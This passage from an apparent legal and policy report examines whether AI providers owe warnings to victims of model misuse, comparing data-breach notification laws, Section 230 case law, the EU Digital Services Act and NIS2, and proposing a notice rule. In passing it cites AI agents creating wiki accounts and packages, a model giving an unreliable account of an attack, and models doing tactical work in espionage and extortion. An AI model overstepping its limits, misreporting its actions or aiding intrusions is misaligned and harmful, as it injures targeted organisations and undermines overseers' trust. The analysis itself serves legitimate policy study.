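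The provider's motives differ as well. OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep quiet about its own agents, whereas a provider that catches a criminal can present itself as the investigator. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations during the ten days after it detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, while OpenAI let 29 days pass in the Medicare case. The delays in this section may therefore be longer than those in typical cases of user misuse. But a provider can more easily keep quiet about a user. Outsiders traced the wiki and RubyGems agents partly because about half the wiki accounts, and many of the packages, had names that pointed to OpenAI. A criminal has no reason to use such names, so a victim may never learn which provider to ask.

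## Data-breach notification laws

The new AI laws require reports to officials, but older data-breach laws require companies to notify the victims themselves. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every American state had one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed similar duties since 2018. Breach laws are the closest existing model for a duty to notify victims of AI misuse. However, they place the duty on the organisation that held the stolen data, so a provider whose model was used to carry out the theft usually has no duty to notify anyone under them.

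### From California to the GDPR

California's data-breach notification law took effect in July 2003. Murciano-Goroff (2019) explains in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* that legislators wanted people to be able to protect themselves after their data was stolen, and hoped that embarrassment would push companies to improve their security. The law defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises personal information a business maintains. Personal information means a name combined with something a thief could use, such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number or medical details, so a company that loses only its secret designs does not have to notify anyone. The law protects Californian residents wherever the company is, so a shop in Oregon must notify its Californian customers if their data is breached.

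The owner of the data must notify the people it describes. A contractor that stores data for someone else must tell the owner. If an intruder broke into a clinic's hosting company, the company would tell the clinic, and the clinic would tell its patients.

California originally required companies to give notice of a breach in "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*. Since January 2026 they have had 30 calendar days from discovering the breach. They may still delay to meet the legitimate needs of the police or to work out how far the breach extends, as Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025) notes. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days, according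 to LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025). Notices follow a set format, with headings such as "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved".

California has no harm threshold, as DWT's *California* points out, so a company must notify people even if it thinks nobody will misuse their data. Many other states excuse companies from notifying people if they conclude the risk is low. Many also have a safe harbour for encrypted data, because a thief without the key cannot read it.

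The GDPR defines a breach more broadly. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that a breach includes any security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An attacker who wipes the clinic's records without copying them has therefore caused a breach. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, must report breaches to the controller.

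Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. The notice must describe in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and the measures taken, and give a contact. The controller need not notify people if it had encrypted the data or has since removed the high risk, and it can make a public announcement if individual notices would take disproportionate effort. Neither article has California's exception for police investigations, although the GDPR's preamble recognises that early disclosure can hamper them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline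 to 96 hours.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers threats as well as breaches. It applies to organisations in important sectors, including many hospitals, energy companies and cloud computing services. If a significant cyber threat may affect their customers, Article 23 requires them to tell those customers what they can do about it and, where appropriate, to describe the threat. This is the closest European rule to a duty to warn of attempted attacks, because it can apply before anyone has broken in. But the duty extends only to recipients of the organisation's own services. If a provider selling API access counts as a cloud service, it might have to warn its customers that thieves are trying to steal their keys, but it would not have to warn the clinic. The directive also lets organisations report threats voluntarily to national incident response teams, which could pass the warning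 on.

### Why the provider usually owes nothing

In the invented clinic case, the man copied records held by the clinic after its security failed. The provider is not the clinic's contractor. Under both the Californian law and the GDPR, the clinic has to notify its patients, but the provider does not have to notify anyone.

The clinic's duty begins only when it learns of the breach, and victims of intrusions are often slow to find out. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the American home improvement chain. The company seems not to have known for months, until the journalist Brian Krebs reported the theft (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*). Krebs had no legal duty to tell anyone, and a provider that learns of the clinic's breach from its logs is in much the same position.

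A warning from the provider would start the clinic's own legal deadlines, which run from when it learns of the breach. A duty on providers to warn the clinic could therefore supply the missing first step, and existing laws would then cover notice to patients. Some organisations would also have a reason to dispute the warning, as several Mexican agencies disputed Gambit's.

These laws don't cover other kinds of misuse. A woman whose public photo Grok turned into a sexual image has not suffered a data breach, and neither has a school that a user is planning to attack.

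Meta had to send breach notices in 2026 after hackers used its AI chatbot to hijack Instagram accounts. The chatbot helped people recover their accounts, but a fault in the system behind it let strangers reset other people's passwords. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the hackers could see private messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta said it did not know what they had accessed. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The hijackings began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta's filing gives 19 June as the date of notice, although Instagram had reportedly begun sending password-reset notifications in early June.

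Meta had to notify these people because they were its account holders, the data was on its servers, and its security had failed. The use of an AI system did not affect this duty. If the hackers had used a Meta model to break into accounts on a rival network, the rival would have had to notify the account holders.

### Stolen records in the provider's logs

Breach laws apply to providers when someone steals their own customers' data. On 8 October 2026 Cathedral, an American security start-up in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, got into an internal Anthropic system without permission. Anthropic noticed two days later and cut off the access the same day, according to *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026). The exposed data included names, email addresses and spending figures from about 100 Korean business accounts.

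*앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified Korea's privacy regulator 21 days after discovering the intrusion and its customers after 28 days. Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each notification. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November. Each violation can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is too little to worry a company of Anthropic's size.

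A provider may also end up holding a stranger's data. When an agent copies a patient database, the provider's abuse-monitoring logs may capture some of the records. In the 2025 extortion campaign, Claude sorted stolen files for the attacker, so Anthropic's computers must have processed some of the files' contents.

Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing it. A provider that keeps logs to detect misuse decides on that purpose itself, so it is arguably the controller of any personal data in them. If the logs included patient records stolen from a clinic, the provider, as controller, would have to protect those records and might have to notify the patients if someone stole the logs. But this would not make it responsible for reporting the original theft, since that was a failure of the clinic's security.

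Article 14 of the GDPR may be more useful to the patients. A controller that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must inform that person, normally within a month. But a provider with thousands of names and no addresses would probably qualify for the exception for disproportionate effort. To find the addresses, its staff might have to search further through stolen medical records.

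A lawyer could make a bolder argument in California, where a business that maintains data it does not own must notify the owner of a breach. The provider maintains a copy of the clinic's records in its logs, and an intruder has acquired those records without permission. On a literal reading, the provider might therefore owe the clinic the warning that is otherwise missing. A court would probably reject this argument, because the thief took the records from the clinic before any copy reached the provider. Legislators presumably had in mind payroll and hosting companies, which hold data that others entrusted to them.

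The provider may also have no logs. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system under which some customers keep the logs in their own storage. If the clinic's attacker had used a key stolen from a bank that stores its own logs, the patients' records could end up with the bank, which would face the same legal questions and know less about how to answer them.

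### Do breach notices work?

The best-known evidence concerns identity theft. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues acknowledge that victims report these crimes themselves, and cite a survey in which 56 per cent of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their details.

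The effect may not have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found a fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010, but no significant change over 2005 to 2019 as a whole. They found no reduction in the number of breaches or records lost. By contrast, Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found significantly fewer breaches at firms after the laws took effect.

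Disclosure laws reveal some breaches that companies would otherwise have hidden, so recorded breaches can rise while actual breaches fall. This makes the laws look less effective than they are. It might explain why Vaaler and Greenwood found no improvement, but it cannot explain the reduction that Kim and colleagues found.

Companies seem to have responded modestly to the laws. Murciano-Goroff tracked the website software of 213,810 firms and found that California's law led firms based there to run versions 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer than they otherwise would have, or about ten days newer on average. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms became more likely to increase spending on cybersecurity and to have an officer in charge of it.

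Fear of losing customers may not be the reason. Hydari and colleagues studied sales at Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure of the 2014 breach, comparing 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. They expected angry customers to leave where they had an alternative, but found no evidence of a decline. Their margins of error would allow a relative fall of around 15 per cent in sales or 5 per cent in visits, so the study rules out only a large boycott.

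Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024) gives the most useful guidance for drafting a new rule because it examines the provisions of these laws separately. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari compared identity theft reports after adoption with those in a weighted mix of states that lacked the provision and whose reports had previously followed a similar path.

| Provision | Average change in identity theft reports |
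|---|---|
| The state's first breach notification law | −5.6% |
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Encrypted data is covered if the thief could decrypt it | −11.5% |
| No exception for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The averages hide large differences between states. Some of the increase in the last row could come from people reporting more thefts after receiving more notices, although Kesari finds little evidence of this. The results for regulators and credit agencies make sense because, unlike most consumers, these bodies know what to do with a notice.

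Consumers often do little after a breach notice. In a survey by the Identity Theft Resource Center (2021), an American nonprofit, 16 per cent of respondents said they took no action. Another 48 per cent changed only the password for the breached account, and 3 per cent froze their credit, which stops a thief from borrowing in their name.

People may do less after a breach than they report. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, analysed passwords from the home computers of 249 volunteers. Of the 63 who had accounts on breached sites, a third changed their passwords after the announcement, and only 13 per cent did so within three months.

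Better wording helps a little. In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) told 1,386 people about real breaches that had exposed their data. Some received only a recommendation to change their password, while others also read about the dangers, received instructions, or both. Those who received both were 1.54 times as likely to report changing their password as those who received only the recommendation, which the researchers call a small effect.

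A clinic with security staff might respond better to a warning than a Yahoo user would, and experiments with notices to hacked websites are more relevant to that question. These results suggest that a provider should send its warning to someone who can act on it and explain exactly what to do.

### A notice rule for AI misuse

A legislature could adapt breach laws to cover intrusions carried out through hosted models. Sexual images and threats of violence would need separate rules, because the remedy is more likely to be removing the image or reporting to the police.

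| Element | Existing breach laws | Possible rule for AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The data holder learns of a breach | A reviewer has good reason to think a user broke into an organisation's systems or seriously tried to, or a serious flag has gone unread for three days |
| Threshold | None in California; risk or high risk under the GDPR | The target could still use the warning to prevent or reduce harm |
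| Recipient | The people in the records, and often a regulator | The organisation attacked, with a copy to the national cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | 30 days in California; 72 hours for European regulators | 24 hours for a first warning, with updates to follow |
| Content | What happened, which data, what to do | The times, the systems involved, indicators of compromise, how certain the provider is, and a contact |

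Suppose the clinic's attacker triggers a flag on Monday night and a reviewer confirms the attack on Tuesday morning. The clinic would hear about it by Wednesday morning. If the clinic is in the EU and quickly confirms the theft, it would have until Saturday to tell its regulator and would have to write to its patients without undue delay.

A trigger based on good reason to suspect an attack would produce some false alarms about authorised tests, but the clinic could quickly clear those up. The three-day limit is needed because a rule based only on what reviewers know would give a provider a reason to leave flags unread. A provider could still avoid the limit by making its classifiers less sensitive.

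The threshold would exclude a single refused request that named the clinic, and Kesari's results give some support to leaving out low-risk cases. It would include many completed thefts, where a warning can still limit the damage. But the provider would have to judge how useful a warning would be to an organisation it knows little about, and it might prefer to avoid the embarrassment of sending one. The threshold would be harder to abuse if the provider had to record each decision not to warn, with its reasons, and a regulator could inspect the record.

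The notice might also reach the wrong people, because the provider could identify the wrong clinic or the intruder could be reading the right clinic's email. Copying the national agency would help with both problems, because the agency may have a phone number for the clinic's security staff. The agency could also follow up if the clinic did nothing. Involving an agency works less well across borders. An American agency may have no working contact at a Vietnamese telecommunications company, and may have political reasons for not looking for one.

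A 24-hour deadline is too slow to stop an attacker who needs three hours, but it is workable, since NIS2 already sets the same limit for early warnings to the authorities about significant incidents. The police may sometimes want to delay notification so they can watch the intruder. In an ordinary breach case, a delay means the patients learn later about a theft that has already happened. Here the intruder might still be inside the clinic's network, taking more records each day, so any delay should require a written request and expire after a few days unless a judge extends it.

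The first warning will contain mistakes, particularly if it relies on the model's description of the attack, which was unreliable in the GTG-1002 case. The provider should separate the evidence in its logs from the model's description, and begin the warning with the steps the clinic should take that day. Criminals will also send fake warnings to get frightened administrators to click on a link. The clinic needs a way to check the message without replying to it, such as calling the national agency and quoting a reference number.

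## The liability of online platforms for what users do

Data-breach laws require the organisation that lost the data to notify people. Online platforms are in a position closer to an AI provider's, because their customers used the service to harm somebody else. Depending on the country and the kind of harm, a platform may be immune, may be protected as long as it removes illegal material it knows about, may be liable only if it meant to help the wrongdoer, or may have to warn people it knows to be in danger.

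### Immunity

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were instructed to call "Ken" on the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who could not change the number because he ran his business from it. More posts followed, and by the end of the month Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL agreed to take down the first post but refused to publish a retraction. Zeran sued, arguing that once he had complained, AOL had to remove the posts promptly, tell its subscribers they were false and screen for new ones.

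Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected all of this under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 statute forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it partly in response to a New York judgment against Prodigy, an online service that screened and edited its bulletin boards. The court had reasoned that this made Prodigy a publisher, strictly liable for its users' libels. A service that screened nothing might have qualified for the more lenient rule for booksellers, who are liable only for libels they know about.

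Zeran argued that Section 230 left the booksellers' rule in place, so AOL was liable once he had told it about the posts. Wilkinson answered that AOL would then have to investigate every complaint and make a quick legal judgment on it. Since AOL could be liable only for leaving posts up, it would tend to delete whatever anyone objected to. Anyone who disliked a post could also create grounds for a lawsuit at no cost, by complaining about it. A company that policed its own service would find more bad material and face more claims based on what it knew, so Wilkinson expected such companies to "eschew any attempts at self-regulation".

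The last argument applies directly to AI providers, which learn of most misuse through their own monitoring. It is a good reason not to make a provider liable simply for what its reviewers find, but a weaker reason for complete immunity. AOL had learned of the posts from Zeran, so a rule limited to outside complaints would not have punished it for monitoring. Immunity also gives a company no legal reason to monitor or to act on what it finds. The worry about excessive deletion matters less for a duty of notice, because a wrongly deleted post silences its author, while a mistaken warning mostly just wastes some of the recipient's time.

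If this immunity covered AI providers, a provider could confirm the attack on the clinic, let the man carry on, tell nobody, and still have a defence to any claim that treated it as the publisher of what he wrote. The immunity has exceptions, including for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims, but it has no exception for a company that knew what its user was doing.

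Section 230 protects companies less in the early stages of a lawsuit than they had hoped. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Meta in litigation over social media addiction. According to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), the court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give blanket immunity from being sued. The privacy group EPIC, in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), explains that a company whose Section 230 defence fails must now wait until the case ends to appeal. In the meantime a victim can ask the trial court to order the company to hand over records, which may be the only way to find out when its staff learned of the misuse.

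### Is a model's output somebody else's content?

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that another "information content provider" supplied. It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, and a company that helped create it loses the protection.

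On a plain reading of the law, an AI provider is at least partly responsible for what its model writes. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI generates content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" what others have written. Reason describes the question as hotly debated, but one of the law's two authors agrees with Gorsuch. Defenders of AI companies reply that a model only rearranges words that people wrote. An opinion piece in the Daily Journal answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human speech also rearranges words people have met before, and nobody thinks this excuses libel.

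The argument for protection is stronger when the user supplies the harmful part, for example by typing a libel and asking the model to correct the spelling. The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as they could, and noted that some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Peter Henderson, in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), thought a company might keep the immunity if its system pieced together extracts from other people's pages, as Google's search results do.

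The clearest recent ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over Facebook ads that swindlers used to lure people into buying Chinese penny stocks. The victims alleged that Meta's own AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes the case. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also hearing the Soelberg family's case against OpenAI, refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the swindlers' "inspiration", but held that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of fraud, because those victims complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads the swindlers had made.

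Other decisions fit this division. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they contained connections that did not appear in any of the linked pages.

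These are early decisions, and the American judges were ruling on unproven allegations. But Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also finds courts becoming more reluctant to apply the immunity at this stage of AI cases. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill stating that AI companies are not immune for content their systems generate. Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it. The bill would change little if other judges follow *Bouck*.

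The images Grok made of real women are a strong case for the *Bouck* approach. The user supplied a photograph and a request, but xAI's software produced the harmful image. The commands that an agent runs on a clinic's network are also the model's output. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the claim that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan concerns what ChatGPT wrote, while the claim that OpenAI should have called the police concerns what she wrote. OpenAI therefore has a better argument that the second claim involves somebody else's information.

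Another part of the March ruling may matter more to victims than the part on immunity. Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. Judge Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on". Under that reasoning, an AI provider would have some knowledge of an attack as soon as its classifier flagged it, before any employee saw the flag. The objection on Goldman's blog, that the judge never properly considered when a machine "knows" something, seems fair, particularly since classifiers are wrong so often. A court could reach a more moderate result by treating the flag as a reason to look and asking whether the company looked soon enough.

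Seeborg also held that the victims did not need to show a special relationship with Meta, because they alleged that it had done more than "sit idle". He applied the distinction between causing harm and failing to help, and treated an AI system that wrote part of a fraud as causing harm.

Seeborg still dismissed the victims' suit in June because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really one of securities fraud, which a federal statute keeps out of state law. A victim who gets past Section 230 must still prove the rest of the claim. Henderson expected the constitutional protection of free speech to be another obstacle, since it may cover much of what chatbots write. But Henderson's analysis assumed models that do not act by themselves, and a court is unlikely to see a command that copies a patient database as protected speech.

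Henderson also noticed that the more a company shapes its model's answers, for instance to make them safer, the more they look like its own speech and the weaker its claim to immunity. This would give companies an incentive to leave their models alone, and would penalise careful companies much as the Prodigy judgment did. The problem would disappear if courts held that newly generated output is never immune, because a careless company would then gain no immunity by leaving its model alone.

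### Protection with conditions

Copyright law takes a middle course between immunity and full liability. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives companies that host other people's files a safe harbour if they remove infringing copies when they learn of them and meet several other conditions. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies a similar rule to all illegal content.

| | US copyright safe harbour for hosts | EU Digital Services Act |
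|---|---|---|
| When a host loses protection | It knows of an infringement, or of facts that make one apparent, and does not promptly remove the file | It knows of illegal content, or for damages claims knows of facts that make it apparent, and does not promptly remove it (Article 6) |
| Complaints | A signed notice identifies the work and the infringing copy | Anyone can send an electronic notice explaining what is illegal and where it is (Article 16) |
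| Duty to search for violations | None | No general duty (Article 8) |
| Repeat offenders | The host must have a policy of closing their accounts "in appropriate circumstances" | Larger platforms must suspend frequent offenders for a time, after a warning (Article 23) |
| Whom the host tells about its decision | The user who posted the file; the complainant hears if the user objects | The user who posted the content and the person who complained |
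| Reports to the police | None | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety (Article 18) |

Both laws recognize only a narrow kind of constructive knowledge. A host cannot ignore facts that make a violation obvious, but it need not look for them. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act adds that a host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily. This partly answers Wilkinson's worry about self-policing. A host that finds something illegal must still act on it, so looking adds a little risk, but the host can remove that risk by deleting what it finds.

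Under these rules, an AI provider would be protected from liability until it learned of the attack on the clinic, and a serious flag might be enough to make the attack apparent. To stay protected, it would then have to stop the man's agent promptly. It would also need a policy for people who return after a ban, which might have led OpenAI to look for Van Rootselaar's second account. These duties would be useful and easier to obey than a general instruction to take reasonable care. But the provider could meet the condition by stopping the agent, without warning the clinic.

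Neither safe harbour is likely to fit AI providers. Both cover the storage of material that users supply, but a model generates much of the harmful material itself. The American one also excludes hosts that profit directly from an infringement they have the right and ability to control. A court could easily apply that exclusion to a company that charges for each request and can halt its model at any step. A legislature that wanted to give AI providers a safe harbour would have to write a new one.

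The complaint procedure in Article 16 would have helped some of the women whose pictures Grok altered. The host must confirm receipt of a complaint and then tell the sender what it decided. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, for example, would have learned from a truthful answer whether X had deleted the images of her or only hidden them from her.

Article 18 is the nearest thing in platform law to a *Tarasoff* duty. A host whose information leads it to suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety "has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place" must promptly inform the police or courts of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The host does not need to know who the victim is.

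This threshold is well below the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required in June 2025. A chat service stores its users' conversations at their request, so it arguably counts as a host for what they type. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France and OpenAI's reviewers had suspected she was likely to shoot someone, Article 18 would probably have required a report. But OpenAI could have argued that its reviewers read the conversations and did not suspect a real crime. The article also does nothing about conversations that nobody has examined, because a host has no general duty to search for threats.

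Article 18 would cover few intrusions. Stealing a clinic's records does not usually threaten anyone's life. An attack on Monterrey's water utility might, as might stealing files that show where victims of domestic violence live. In those cases the warning would go to the authorities, who would decide whether to pass it on.

### Liability for helping

A company without immunity may still escape liability because it did not take part in the wrong. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, because ISIS had used their services to recruit and raise money. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

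According to the court's official summary, aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like any of their billions of other users, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used their services to plan the attack. They might have done too little to remove ISIS, but the family could not point to any duty to cut off customers found using a service for illegal ends. Criminals use platforms, the court said, but "the same could be said of cell phones, email, or the internet generally" (quoted in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*).

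The comparison with a phone company fits AI providers badly because a model takes part in a criminal's conversation instead of only carrying it. Under *Taamneh*, a plaintiff who shows a great deal of help needs to show less knowledge, and vice versa. A victim of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the tactical work, could therefore argue that the provider needed to know only a little. The victim would still have to show that the provider took part consciously, which is hard if its staff had not yet reviewed the flagged activity.

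The families in Tumbler Ridge claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the attacker, and they allege that she used its service to plan the attack. But OpenAI's staff banned her account, which does not look like an effort to help her succeed, even if they should have done more afterwards. The families' negligence claim seems stronger because it does not require them to prove that OpenAI intended to help her.

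In March 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some connections, but it closed only 32 accounts for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

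The Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement. A service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and a plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that its service was good for little else. Knowing that particular customers infringe and continuing to serve them is not enough. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that this seems to discard an older test, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

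Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule far too generous. She wrote that it would let an internet company knowingly sell a connection to a customer whose previous supplier had cut him off for years of piracy. She also thought the decision made the copyright safe harbour pointless for companies like Cox, because they no longer face the liability it protects against. Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule. A safe harbour for AI providers would have the same problem if they were not otherwise liable, because they would not work to meet its conditions.

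If the majority's rule governed AI misuse, a provider could confirm that the man was attacking the clinic, keep taking his money and owe the clinic nothing. That would be a bad result, and the decision does not require it. *Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, which does not expressly impose liability for other people's infringements, and the court was unwilling to extend that liability. Negligence law has no such limit. An AI provider can also read the commands and stop them, whereas the court stressed that an internet company knows which connection was used but not which person in a household or coffee shop used it, and cannot directly control what that person does.

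Sotomayor's approach would treat the clinic differently. She would infer an intention to help from sufficiently specific knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox was not liable because it did not know who was infringing. A provider whose reviewer has confirmed the attack knows the account, the target and the next command, and if it leaves the agent running, its position is close to that of the person who hands over the gun. The provider would still know exactly which crime it was helping with even if the attacker's name was hidden by the use of a stolen key.

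Even under Sotomayor's approach, a provider can avoid liability for helping a criminal by closing the account, so the threat of that liability gives it no reason to tell the victim.

### Failure to warn

One American decision does address warnings. Model Mayhem was a networking site with over 600,000 members, where aspiring models posted profiles. Two men posing as talent scouts used it to find women, lured them to Florida for fake auditions, drugged and raped them, and sold recordings of the rapes. One woman, suing as Jane Doe, alleged that the site's owner, Internet Brands, knew of the scheme by August 2010, when it sued the site's previous owners for not disclosing that the scheme could lead to legal claims. One of the men contacted her in February 2011. Internet Brands denied nearly all of her allegations.

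In *Doe v. Internet Brands, Inc.* (Clifton, 2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block Doe's claim that the company had failed to warn her. She was not asking it to remove anything or monitor its users. The company could have written its own warning and emailed it to members or posted it as a notice, so a duty to warn would not treat it as the publisher of someone else's information. The court did not decide whether Internet Brands had a special relationship with its members that would create such a duty.

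The same court applied this reasoning to the dating site Match.com. The law firm Fenwick reports that a woman could pursue a claim that the site had failed to act on complaints about a dangerous man it had introduced to her. The stalking victim now suing OpenAI is in a similar position if, as she reportedly says, she herself warned the company about the user.

Later cases have marked out the limits of a platform's duty to warn. In *Doe v. Grindr Inc.* (Ikuta, 2025), a boy who had used a dating app for adults sued its owner. The Goldman blog post *Ninth Circuit Says Section 230 Preempts “Defective Design” Claims* quotes the court's view that a platform has no duty to warn of "a general possibility of harm" when it has no independent knowledge of a particular scheme. The post also argues that the court decided *Internet Brands* wrongly, because the men found their victims through profiles that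 users had posted. But the same court kept the distinction between publishing and warning in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc.* (Forrest, 2025), a suit by two victims of child sexual exploitation. *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025) reports that Section 230 barred their claim that the company had profited from trafficking, but not their claims for negligence and for a badly designed system for reporting abuse.

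These cases suggest that Section 230 would not block a duty to warn the clinic, even if a court treated everything in the provider's logs as the man's own content. The warning would be the provider's own words. The provider would also know of a particular attack on a particular organisation, which is much more than knowing that harm is generally possible.

However, a provider's liability could depend on how it learned of an attack. Clifton pointed out that Internet Brands had apparently learned of the rapists from outside, not by monitoring its site, whereas an AI provider usually learns of an attack from its own monitoring. If courts made that difference decisive, Anthropic could face a claim over the Mexican agencies for what Gambit told it, but not for what its own staff had found earlier. This would protect monitoring, as Wilkinson wanted, but it would excuse the provider in the cases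 it knew most about. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *Doe v. Internet Brands, Inc.*, raises the opposite concern, that companies exposed to such claims may stop investigating dangers. It also questions whether the warnings would work. That doubt is reasonable for a general email to 600,000 models, who could do little except be careful, but it is less persuasive for a message telling one clinic which server an intruder is using.

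The harder problem is that the clinic has no relationship with the provider. Jane Doe was a member of the site, and her best argument for a duty rested on her relationship with the company. The clinic would have to rely instead on the provider's control over the man or the provider's own part in the attack.

### Removal and notice

Apart from these few cases, platform law rarely requires a company to tell victims anything they do not already know. It leaves victims to find the harmful material and complain, after which the company removes it, as American platforms now must with intimate images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. This works for a film studio that searches the internet for copies of its films. It also worked up to a point for Zeran, who learned from phone calls that something was wrong.

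Under both the copyright safe harbour and the Digital Services Act, a host that removes material must tell the person who posted it, so that he can object. This is sensible because a company can easily delete lawful speech by mistake. But neither law generally requires the host to tell the person pictured that the material existed. If a platform finds and deletes a sexual image that its subject has never seen, she may not be told about it, even though the man who posted it receives an explanation.

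This system is even less suited to an intrusion. The clinic cannot complain about an attack it does not know about, and the provider has no post to delete. The commands have already run, and the patients' records are on the man's own computer.

The Digital Services Act does contain one rule of the kind the clinic needs. Under Article 32, an online marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product through its site must contact the people who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details, and tell them that the product is illegal, who sold it and how they can seek redress. If it cannot reach all of them, it must publish the information on its site. Legislators evidently thought that buyers of a dangerous toy might not know about the danger, and that removing the listing would not protect those who already had the toy. A similar rule for AI providers would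 require them to contact the organisations whose networks their models had entered, and to publish technical indicators when they could not identify those organisations. Contacting them would be harder, because an AI provider may have only the address of a server, while a marketplace already has its customers' email addresses.

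## How internet service providers handle abuse reports

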